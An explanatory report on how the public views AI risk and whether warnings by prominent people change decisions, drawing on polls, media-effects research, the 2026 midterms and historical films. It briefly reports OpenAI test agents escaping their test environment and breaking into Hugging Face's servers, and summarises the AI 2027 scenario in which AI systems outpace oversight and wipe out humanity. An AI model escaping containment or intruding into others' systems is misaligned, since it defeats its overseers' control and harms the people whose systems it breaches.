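# Public communication about AI risk and the influence of prominent voices

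## What is public communication about AI risk, and what does the public already think?

Public communication about AI risk is telling people outside the field what harm artificial intelligence could do, usually in the hope that they will think or act differently. AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from AI, and the term covers a wide range of harms. Some are harms that people already experience or expect soon, such as lost jobs, faked pictures and voices, and chatbots that deepen a teenager's despair. Another kind is misuse, in which a criminal or a government uses an AI system to break into computers or to help design a weapon. The most extreme kind is loss of human control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people who run them and nobody can stop them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. People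 who warn of existential risk from AI mostly have in mind superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

Scientists, heads of AI companies, campaigners, journalists and creators (people who build an audience by publishing videos or posts online) all communicate with the public about AI risk. One person may do several kinds of this communication in a week, but the kinds are worth distinguishing because their aims differ.

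Public relations serves a client, so a company's press office tries to make the company look competent and trustworthy through press releases, briefings, interviews and essays under the chief executive's name. Advocates serve a cause and want a particular decision, such as a law or a halt to the training of larger models. They pick an audience that could bring it about, test wordings on that audience and repeat whichever works. Journalists owe their readers a checked account of what happened, with a reply from anyone who comes off badly in it, but they tend to favor conflict and novelty. Science communicators try to explain what researchers know and how sure they are of it, and in principle they leave the audience to decide what to do. In practice these roles overlap. A professor who signs an open letter has moved from science communication into advocacy, and an AI company that publishes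 research on the dangers of its own product is doing science communication and public relations in the same document.

### Framing, narrative, thought leaders and salience

Framing means presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out. Data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI systems run, can be framed in more than one way. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) describes polling from earlier that year in which Americans were wary of having one nearby because of its effects on the environment and resources, though more expected it to help local tax revenue than to hurt it. A developer who talks about tax revenue and a campaigner who talks about electricity may both be describing the same data centre truthfully.

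A narrative is broader than a frame. It is a story about what is happening, who is responsible and what people should do. The FrameWorks Institute has studied how Americans think about AI since 2022, and in late 2026 one of its researchers argued in an essay for The Contrarian that the public draws on two such stories, progress towards utopia and unavoidable apocalypse. The essay's example of the utopian story is a piece in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, compared AI to "magic". The apocalyptic story appears in articles about whether AI will kill us all. FrameWorks objects that both stories make the outcome seem inevitable, which implies that nobody is responsible for it and nothing can be done. The institute would prefer people to think of AI as a product, which companies make and lawmakers can regulate. The essay gives no figures on how much describing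 AI this way changes people's views, so the recommendation is informed opinion for now.

Altman is also a thought leader, a person whose public statements others use to decide what to think about a subject. A thought leader need not be famous. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) summarises research on elections in the 1940s, which found that voters were swayed mainly by opinion leaders they met in person in their own communities. On AI, such a person might be a colleague who has tried many chatbots.

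Salience is how important people consider an issue relative to others, as distinct from their opinions about it. A voter can believe that AI may one day escape human control and still choose a candidate based on grocery prices. Polls on AI mostly measure opinions, and recent evidence on these is plentiful.

### What people think of AI

The FrameWorks essay quotes figures showing that 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 believe AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. Both numbers match Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports on its survey with Bentley University. Gallup also found 30% in 2023 and 36% in 2025, so the rise is 20 points from the 2024 low but 17 points from 2023. Either way, most of the rise came in the last year.

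The change is smaller among adults of all ages. In 2026, 39% said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier but close to the 40% of 2023. The most common answer, from 52%, was that AI does equal amounts of harm and good.

A longer series of surveys points to the same difference between young adults and everyone else. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the latest results, from 3,488 adults surveyed between 22 and 28 June 2026.

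| Year | More concerned than excited, all adults (Pew Research Center) | More concerned than excited, ages 18–29 (Pew Research Center) | AI does more harm than good, ages 18–29 (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 30% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 27% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 36% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% |

Concern among all adults jumped between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly changed since. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and it was reaching a mass audience during the jump. Widely reported open letters about the dangers of AI also appeared in 2023, so the trend alone doesn't show whether the product or the warnings caused the increase. Adults under 30 were the least worried age group at first, but their concern kept rising. In 2026 a majority of them were more concerned than excited for the first time, while the share who were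 more excited had fallen from 25% in 2021 to 11%.

Negative views of AI are common even among young people who use it. *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of, and angry about, artificial intelligence* (The 74, 2026) reports on another Gallup survey, of 1,572 people aged 14 to 29, from February and March 2026. Respondents used AI slightly more than the year before, but 31% said it made them angry, up nine points, and only 22% said it made them excited, down 14. Anxiety held steady at 42%. Even the heaviest users had grown angrier and less hopeful. Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski's working theory is that students close to graduation fear AI is taking the jobs they trained for. Pew Research Center (2026) likewise found chatbot use rising across the population while views of AI tilted negative, including among young adults.

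In Pew Research Center's June survey, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. When Gallup asked about the next ten years, 79% expected fewer jobs, up from 73% in 2025. Only 6% of the same respondents expected more jobs, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. But just 27% of workers feared that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier, as Saad (2026) reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*. Many Americans therefore seem to expect AI to take jobs, but mostly other people's. The comparison is imperfect because the question about workers' own jobs covers all technology, not just AI.

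The newest evidence on public views about loss of control comes from the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Democrats were more likely to say too quickly (76%) than Republicans (54%), but support for keeping AI under human control was similar in both parties. According to the Los Angeles Times, in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure human control of AI, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said it of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Labow also reports that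 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

There is little sign that the public had followed the heads of AI companies who were calling for a slowdown by the time of that poll. Seven months earlier, in a survey of 17–23 February, 63% had already said that AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The comparison is rough, because 16% of the February respondents answered "not sure", whereas the three substantive answers in September account for nearly everyone. Excluding the unsure respondents raises the February figure to 75%, so adjusting for this difference does not reveal an increase.

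People outside the United States also want AI to be regulated. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They first asked how far people agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7, and found strong support in all seven countries. They then showed each person pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals and asked which was better. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed for safety or innovation, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's choices.

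People favoured safety over innovation by 12 percentage points, a gap about four times as large as for either of the other two features. In China the difference was in the same direction but too small to rule out chance. These preferences did not differ between people who described themselves as left-wing and right-wing, but people who saw AI as risky favoured safety more strongly.

However, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to read about the benefits and risks of AI just before they chose. This is a sensible way to get considered answers, but it cannot show whether anyone would have raised the subject unprompted.

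### The gap between concern and salience

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, an organisation that wants to mobilise the public on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, report that around 60% of people in this survey and others say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and that only 31% of Seismic's respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Yet respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment among the world's problems.

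Search data fits the ranking. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through three years of prominent warnings, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. Seismic is not neutral here, because Trippenbach and colleagues argue, partly from their own message tests, that campaigners should talk about jobs and children and not about extinction. One premise of that argument is that AI has low salience.

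Pollsters with no such stake have also found that people put other concerns first. Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked people in 107 countries to name the most important problem facing their country. About a third of Americans named politics and government, and about a third of younger Americans named the economy or the cost of living, according to the Associated Press article *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026).

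The November midterm elections offer a rough test of whether AI became a higher priority for the public during 2026. About four in ten voters said the economy was the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten said the state of democracy, PBS News reported in *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That leaves about three in ten for all other issues combined, so AI cannot have been the top issue for many voters.

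The CBS News exit poll of thousands of voters gives a different impression. AI data centres were a major factor for over half of them, though not the most important issue, and big majorities opposed having one built in their community. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) found that seven in ten adults were already opposed in May, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Candidates had noticed this opposition, and two winners, Sherrod Brown in Ohio's Senate race and Gina Hinojosa in Texas's governor's race, made data centres central to their campaigns.

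So salience probably did rise in the United States, at least for this one local and visible part of AI, but it is hard to tell by how much. A voter may have half a dozen "major factors", and some objections to data centres are about the environment and resources and would apply to any very large industrial building. In the exit poll, though, voters who think AI does more harm than good were the ones opposed to a data centre near them. Measuring the rise would require asking similar samples the same ranking question in both years, whereas Seismic surveyed adults in five countries and CBS News surveyed Americans who voted.

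### Why the wording matters so much

Much of the gap comes from how pollsters ask the question. When they name a danger, respondents only have to recognise it and agree that it is bad, and they can do so for any number of dangers. That is how eight in ten adults could call human control highly important and about eight in ten could say the same of protecting workers. When pollsters ask for the single most important problem, respondents who answer "AI" cannot also answer "the economy".

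Gallup's version of that question, which it has asked Americans for around 90 years, puts a subject like AI at an even greater disadvantage because it offers no list of issues. The Greek news site Newsbomb, in *Gallup*, attributes the question's predictive power to people answering in their own words. An issue registers only if people think of it unprompted, and they think of last week's bills more easily than a scenario about future machines.

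Open questions, however, can miss concern about AI. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota quoted in the Los Angeles Times, said his first concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He imagined self-driving trucks on the motorway around the clock, and also mentioned *The Terminator*. Someone with those worries may well answer "jobs" when asked for the country's biggest problem, and the pollster would then record the answer under the economy instead of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that this is common. They think most people see AI as one of several forces that make life more pressured and less stable, rather than as a separate problem. If they are right, open questions understate how much AI worries people. Questions that name the danger overstate concern, because some of those who agree had not thought about AI until the pollster mentioned it.

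Even two questions that both name AI can give very different results. Most voters in the CBS News exit poll thought AI did more harm than good, but only 39% of adults in Gallup's poll did. The polls were taken several months apart, and voters are not a cross-section of adults, but the most likely reason for the gap is the middle answer, equal harm and good, which more than half of Gallup's respondents chose. A campaigner and a company lobbyist can therefore give a senator opposing impressions of public opinion, each by truthfully citing a poll.

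## How could public attention change decisions about AI?

A warning about AI has to pass through several steps before it can change a decision. People have to come across the warning and take it in, and some of them have to change their minds or care more about a danger they already accepted. Politicians then have to notice this and expect to gain votes or take blame for what they do. Finally, a legislature has to pass a law, or a company has to change its plans because it fears the law, its customers or its own staff. Political scientists and communication researchers have studied most of these steps, usually one at a time, and know more about the early ones than the late ones.

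### From a message to a priority

American social scientists who began studying propaganda around 1940 expected to find a gullible public but found that people were hard to persuade (Iyengar, Peters and Kinder, 1982, *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*). Later research kept finding that propaganda strengthens the views people already hold and seldom changes them. News coverage has a clearer effect on how important people think an issue is, which tends to increase with the prominence of the coverage. Researchers call this effect agenda-setting.

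In the classic test, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying, and measured how much attention nine news outlets gave to each issue. The voters' concerns matched the coverage almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.967 for prominent stories and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 would be an exact match.

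A correlation that high can easily arise when only a handful of issues are compared, and McCombs and Shaw said that theirs did not prove an effect. Editors might have been covering what their readers already worried about. McCombs and Shaw thought this unlikely, because five of the nine outlets were national and none of the others was based in Chapel Hill. But the war in Vietnam could have worried both voters and editors. Bartels (1993), in *Messages received*, makes the general point that studies following coverage and opinion over time usually cannot separate the effect of the media from that of the events. The same doubt applies to a later review by McCombs, in which most comparisons of this kind give correlations of 0.5 or more.

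Iyengar and colleagues got around this difficulty with experiments. They showed people a series of evening newscasts edited to include extra stories about one problem, such as weaknesses in American defences. Those viewers came to see the problem as more important than did viewers whose newscasts left it out. They also gave it more weight when they judged the president's performance, which gives a president a reason to care which problems the news covers.

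Many people learn about an issue from someone they know rather than from the news. Research in the 1940s on local opinion leaders led Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld to describe a two-step flow, in which ideas pass from the media to attentive people and from them to everyone else. For *Personal Influence* (1955), they asked about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, who had influenced their choices in shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. Most women who led opinion on one of these subjects did not lead it on the others. By the same logic, the colleague whom everyone consults about chatbots may have no influence on their views about regulation. The study relied on the women remembering correctly who had influenced them, so it is better evidence that such conversations happen than of how much they influence people's choices.

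On technical subjects, people also rely on elite cues, signals from public figures or parties they trust, which save them the work of judging the evidence. *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) tracked Americans' concern about the climate from 2002 to 2010. The state of the economy and cues from politicians had the largest effects, while the publication of scientific information had very little. This is also a study of trends over time, so Bartels's warning applies, but the result is consistent with how climate opinion split by party as the science grew firmer.

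*AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum essay written after Microsoft's Bing chatbot alarmed its early users, argues for avoiding that split. It says that beliefs about AI were still weak and did not follow party lines, so warnings that sounded arrogant or overconfident could do lasting damage. In late 2026 voters of both parties still held similar views on human control of AI, and Republicans were getting conflicting cues. President Trump opposed binding rules, but Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (2026), names three Republican senators, Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn, among the leaders of the push to act.

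### From a priority to a decision

A politician can ignore a majority with little electoral risk if nobody in it will vote on the issue. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) compared public opinion with policy on 39 questions across the American states. Policy tended to move with opinion, but it matched what the majority wanted only about half the time, and more often on salient issues. Trippenbach and colleagues write that when salience is low, the preferences of elites and the workings of institutions mostly determine the outcome. They expected this to favour technology companies in the United States, because the industry was already copying the crypto lobby's method of spending money to elect friendly legislators.

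The November 2026 midterm elections tested that method. Crypto and AI companies spent $250 million through super PACs, groups that may spend without limit on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. By the next morning, news organisations had called twelve of the competitive races in which these groups took sides. The side they backed lost nine of them, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

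The results look more even in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), which leaves out the crypto money. Leading the Future, a network that wants light regulation, backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 won, though many had safe seats. Public First, which wants stricter rules and has money from the AI company Anthropic, backed 17, and 10 won. Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, lost his primary even though Public First outspent Leading the Future on the race by $15 million to $8 million.

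None of this isolates the effect of AI. The Democrats won heavily across the country, and much of the industry's money had gone to Republicans, who would have lost many of these races anyway. Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the voters' backlash. But politicians act on what they believe about voters, and many seem surer that AI mattered. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that some members of Congress took the result as a mandate to act against the technology companies. The press encouraged that reading. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in key races. A candidate who reads this before the next election may become more cautious about the industry's support, even if the analysis is wrong.

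Laws respond unevenly to public concern. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that a big change needs three things at once: a problem that people recognise, a proposal that specialists have already worked out, and a favourable political mood. A shocking event can briefly bring them together, creating what Kingdon called a policy window. People with a finished proposal can then get it passed, while those who start drafting after the event may be too late. The theory explains past laws better than it predicts new ones, because almost any law has some event before it.

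In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (Zvi, 2026) quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that the salience of AI had risen as much in one week as in the whole year before, though it still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues. Members of Congress reacted more strongly. Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superintelligence and used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, went to Washington to meet one representative and answered questions from about six. One congressman, Greg Casar, was ready to react when the news broke because he had taken the danger seriously since reading the book Soares wrote about it with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

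Wiblin doubts that this window is wide enough. He thinks an AI bill could get the 60 of 100 Senate votes needed to get past a filibuster, but overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House. The Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Congress can still question company staff under oath and attach measures to bills that the president would find hard to veto, such as the defence budget. Wiblin expects anything stronger to require another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face break-in. He wants people to draft good laws now, because the lawmakers who take up the subject after a disaster will know less about it and the public will be angrier.

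Companies may respond to public attention before any law exists. Executives can anticipate stricter rules, towns can refuse sites for data centres, and employees can quit. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer, resigned because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. The evidence that public attention influences companies in these ways is mostly individual cases like this one, and a company that slows down usually has commercial and technical reasons as well.

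### How an audience of ten million shrinks

To see how the chain affects a large audience, suppose ten million American adults start watching a documentary about AI risk, and six in ten already agree with its message. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Link | Invented rate | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Start watching | – | 10,000,000 |
| Take in the message | 40% | 4,000,000 |
| Agree with it afterwards | 64% (the 60% who already did, plus a tenth of the others) | 2,560,000 |
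| Come to rank AI among their top three issues | 5% | 128,000 |
| Still rank it there six months later | 25% | 32,000 |
| Write to their representative or visit the office | 10% | 3,200 |

The House has 435 members, so each office hears from about seven people. If this wins over five members, and five votes would decide one AI bill in fifty, the film has a 2% chance of changing whether any given AI bill passes.

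The example also shows why it matters which link a campaign works on. The film changed the minds of 160,000 people, but they account for only 200 of the 3,200 contacts, and the rest come from people who agreed all along. Persuading every doubter who took in the film's message would have raised the total only to 5,000, because most people already agreed. Doubling the share who make AI a priority, from 5% to 10%, would have raised it to 6,400.

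Real campaigns can do better than this, because viewers talk to people who did not watch and journalists report on the film. A shock can raise several of the rates at once. The viewers may also include the president, as they did in 1983.

### Nuclear war on television

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the Midwest and the misery of its survivors. An estimated 80 to 100 million people watched it. Peace activists who wanted a nuclear freeze, a halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons, organised viewing parties in the hope of winning recruits. Supporters of President Reagan's arms policy feared they would succeed.

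For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone on the evening *The Day After* was broadcast, some before the film and some after it. Views on armaments and nuclear war did not shift, and messages to the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups showed no new movement forming. The one surprise was a rally in Reagan's favour. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze had few people left to persuade, because as many as eight in ten Americans already supported a freeze in 1982, according to Overpeck (2012) in *‘Remember! It’s Only a Movie!’*. Overpeck also describes two families, on opposite sides of the argument, whom a television programme interviewed about the film. Both thought the film opposed nuclear deterrence, and neither family changed its opinions.

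A survey that asked about priorities found much more change. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient, and people were more likely to say they would do something against it. They had also become more pessimistic about surviving a war and about whether their own actions could help prevent one. Many of these changes appeared in people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak credit the publicity around it, which is plausible, but Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on missiles in Europe three days after the broadcast, and that may also have contributed. The survey by Crossen and colleagues is less open to this objection because both halves took place on one evening, though it could only measure first reactions. The two surveys suggest that the film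 and the controversy around it made nuclear war a higher priority without changing many opinions, and that few people acted on their intentions.

The larger claims for the film depend on its effect on Reagan, who saw it at Camp David about a month before the public did and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, says the film helped bring about "Reagan's Reversal", the president's turn towards a more conciliatory policy on the Soviet Union. Lowry, in *How ‘The Day After’ brought Americans together*, says it "almost surely" helped hasten the end of the Cold War. Neither claim rests on a measurement. In the same diary entry, which Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers* reproduces at greater length, Reagan concluded that the United States must do all it could to have a deterrent, which was already his policy. He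 went on placing new missiles in Europe, and talks on reducing nuclear arms did not resume for more than a year. Overpeck notes that the Soviet military had nearly mistaken a NATO exercise for an attack earlier that November, which could have sobered Reagan even without the film. Craig himself told GBH, in *Forty years after The Day After* (2023), that the shift in public opinion was "nominal". So if the film did change policy, it probably did so through its effect on Reagan rather than on public opinion.

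The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues published their warnings about nuclear winter in the same weeks. They calculated that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and chill the land, so that even a limited war could threaten human survival. Sagan appeared on ABC's panel discussion right after the film, which makes the effects of the two almost impossible to separate. Neither seems to have made Americans feel that war was closer. In a master's thesis on both, Powell finds that the expectation of imminent nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was already falling. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, later said that models of nuclear winter had influenced him. This is a politician's recollection, but it again concerns influence on a single decision-maker.

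Campaigners on AI often cite *The Day After* as proof that a frightening story can sway the public. Trippenbach and colleagues, who advise against talk of extinction, accept that the film worked but argue that AI is different. People had seen photographs of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and in 1983 millions still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, so viewers could connect the film to something real, whereas nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. That difference is real, but it is an odd explanation for the film's success, since the surveys found so little change of opinion. Nuclear winter would be a better comparison for AI, because nobody had seen that either and people knew it only from scientists' models, though its effect on the public is even less clear.

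Nuclear weapons also differed from AI in that governments owned them, and two governments could agree to build fewer. Private companies develop AI in competition with one another, and hundreds of millions of people use their products. Few voters in 1983 would have felt the loss of a missile, whereas slowing AI down could deprive some voters today of a tool they like. But AI already has visible effects on jobs, schools and neighbourhoods, so voters have more reasons to pay attention to it than viewers in Kansas had to think about warheads.

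### An Inconvenient Truth

The other common example is *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 documentary built around Al Gore's lecture on climate change. Trippenbach and colleagues list it among films that raised an issue's salience and mobilised the public. Researchers measured this film's effect on behaviour as well as opinion. In *An Inconvenient Truth Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, Nolan (2010) questioned people before and after they saw it. Viewers' knowledge, concern and willingness to act all increased, but a follow-up a month later found that willingness did not necessarily lead to action. Cinema audiences had also chosen to see a film about global warming, so they may have been easier to persuade than the general public.

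Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, studied whether Gore's climate documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* led people to buy carbon offsets, voluntary payments that fund cuts in emissions elsewhere. In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose by 50% in places within ten miles of a showing, relative to places further away. Jacobsen found little evidence that the new buyers bought again a year later.

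Congress was much slower. In 2009 the House passed a bill to cap emissions, but the Senate never passed it. The first very large federal climate law came in 2022, sixteen years after the film. By then opinion on the climate had split by party. Gore was a former Democratic vice-president, and some Republicans may have taken his prominence as a cue for which side to take, though party leaders gave them plenty of other cues in those years.

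### Is priority what is missing?

In a November 2026 article, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and whose podcast Wiblin hosts, argued for making AI risk a higher priority for the public. It argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue is not yet extremely important to them. Politicians fear being blamed for a disaster, especially one they had been warned about. In its view, if AI risk became the country's first concern, or perhaps its second or third, the American government could stop the race to superintelligence without much difficulty, because only a few thousand people know how to do the work, and they need expensive machines made in a handful of factories and kept in buildings whose locations are known. China might then agree to a treaty in its own interest, and if it did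 not, the United States could use trade concessions, threats or, as a last resort, sabotage.

The advice that follows is to talk to friends, post under one's own name and contact representatives in person. According to the article, over 90% of congressional staff surveyed say that a visit or a personal email from a constituent would help to sway an undecided member. On most issues an office hears from almost nobody, so it might notice the seven messages in the invented example. Staff may overstate how much they listen, though, and their answers don't cover members who have already made up their minds. *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (Bergan, 2009) provides better evidence from an experiment in New Hampshire. Campaigners emailed a randomly chosen group of state legislators about a workplace smoking ban, and the emails had a substantial effect on how those legislators voted. However, New Hampshire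 is a small state, and the bill was modest and faced no threat of a presidential veto.

Much of this argument is well supported. Agreement is already widespread, public attention to an issue makes policy follow opinion more closely, and politicians were paying attention to AI after the midterms. The weakest part is the step from AI becoming a top priority to an effective halt. That step depends on a government under pressure choosing measures that reduce the danger, when it might instead pass something popular about data centres or chatbots. It also depends on China responding as hoped.

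Others think that ordinary people have little influence on decisions about AI. *How can average people contribute to AI safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a passage by Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In the passage, the only people with any influence on the course of AI are the employees of AI companies and some people in government and the military, a tiny fraction of the population. The history of *The Day After* partly supports this view, since the most important effect anyone claims for the film came through its influence on the president. On this view, a campaigner would achieve more by briefing fifty officials than by reaching ten million viewers.

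Both sides can agree that a few people make the decisions, but not on whether those people would decide differently if voters cared more. There is good reason to think members of Congress would, because they face elections and the evidence on salience is about people like them. It is much less clear whether a company's unelected researchers would, or a president who cannot run again.

The speed of AI progress also supports the view that insiders matter most. Wiblin himself thinks AI systems may be able to take over all AI research as soon as 2027. The new Congress sits until January 2029, so the next national election could come after the most important decisions.

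## What have warnings by prominent people achieved so far?

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* argued in 2014 that advanced AI could end humanity, but such warnings only became front-page news in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Since then they have drawn a lot of coverage, several official replies and, in 2026, some voluntary changes at AI companies. They have not yet led to a US federal law that limits how companies build their most powerful systems. It is hard to say how much the warnings themselves caused these responses, because the strongest warnings came just after AI systems had done something alarming.

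### The pause letter and the one-sentence statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible. No leading lab paused, and within four months Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

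Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has since called for a slowdown himself but still thinks the letter came too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those models for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

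In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside "societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Bengio signed this one too, along with Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The research group Rethink Priorities showed the sentence to a sample of Americans, and 59% agreed while 26% disagreed. It then surveyed a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. This time, 31% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts their explanations by theme. The last column below converts each figure into a rough share of everyone in the second survey. Some people gave more than one reason.

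| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Rough share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% | 7% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% | 7% |
| AI will stay under human control | 9% | 3% |
| AI has benefits | 9% | 3% |
| AI is not capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5% | 2% |
| The idea comes from science fiction | 3% | 1% |

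Few people dismissed the danger as fantasy. The most common objection was that other risks mattered more, a comparison the sentence prompted by naming pandemics and nuclear war. Younger objectors were more likely to raise this objection than older ones (43% versus 28%), and many people mentioned climate change, which the sentence leaves out. Others were waiting for evidence. One respondent pointed out that 39 years had passed since they wrote a 1984 paper on how AI would destroy humanity.

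The 59% agreement is weaker evidence of the statement's influence than it looks, because nobody had asked the same question before the statement came out. Most Americans would accept the sentence when shown it, but they may have agreed all along. Agreeing also did not mean being pessimistic about AI overall. In another Rethink Priorities survey, 48% leaned towards thinking AI would do more good than harm, and 31% leaned towards the opposite.

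As of late 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues considered the CAIS statement the most successful attempt to draw public and media attention to the risks of AI. Yet the low volume of searches for "AI extinction" suggests that little lasting interest followed the statement, the pause letter or the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

Search data can understate public interest. Services such as Google Trends report search volume relative to the chart's peak, so modest interest can look like none beside a later spike. People who had just read a news story about the statement also had little reason to search for it. But if the warnings had left millions of people wanting to know more, a chart covering three years ought to show it.

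Governments seemed to take more notice. At Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. President Biden had just ordered the developers of the most powerful models to share the results of their safety tests with the government. The warnings probably influenced the wording of both documents, since official texts on AI had hardly mentioned extinction or loss of control before. But ministers would have wanted to say something about ChatGPT anyway. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

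In January 2026, Amodei wrote that "doomerism", which often used language resembling religion or science fiction, had peaked in 2023 and 2024, and that talk had since turned to AI's opportunities (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He regretted this shift because he thought real danger was considerably closer in 2026 than in 2023.

### A scenario, a book and a call for a ban

Three warnings stood out in 2025. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over the work of AI research and improve so fast that their makers lose track of them. In one of its two endings, the AI systems wipe out humanity.

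*AI 2027* got a burst of media attention, but Trippenbach and colleagues say this did not lead to public engagement. They blame exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling, which would make the later months of the scenario feel unreal. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from general research on the bias, not a study of the scenario's readers. Vice-President J. D. Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read the scenario. Two months later, the administration published America's AI Action Plan, which aimed to speed up AI development.

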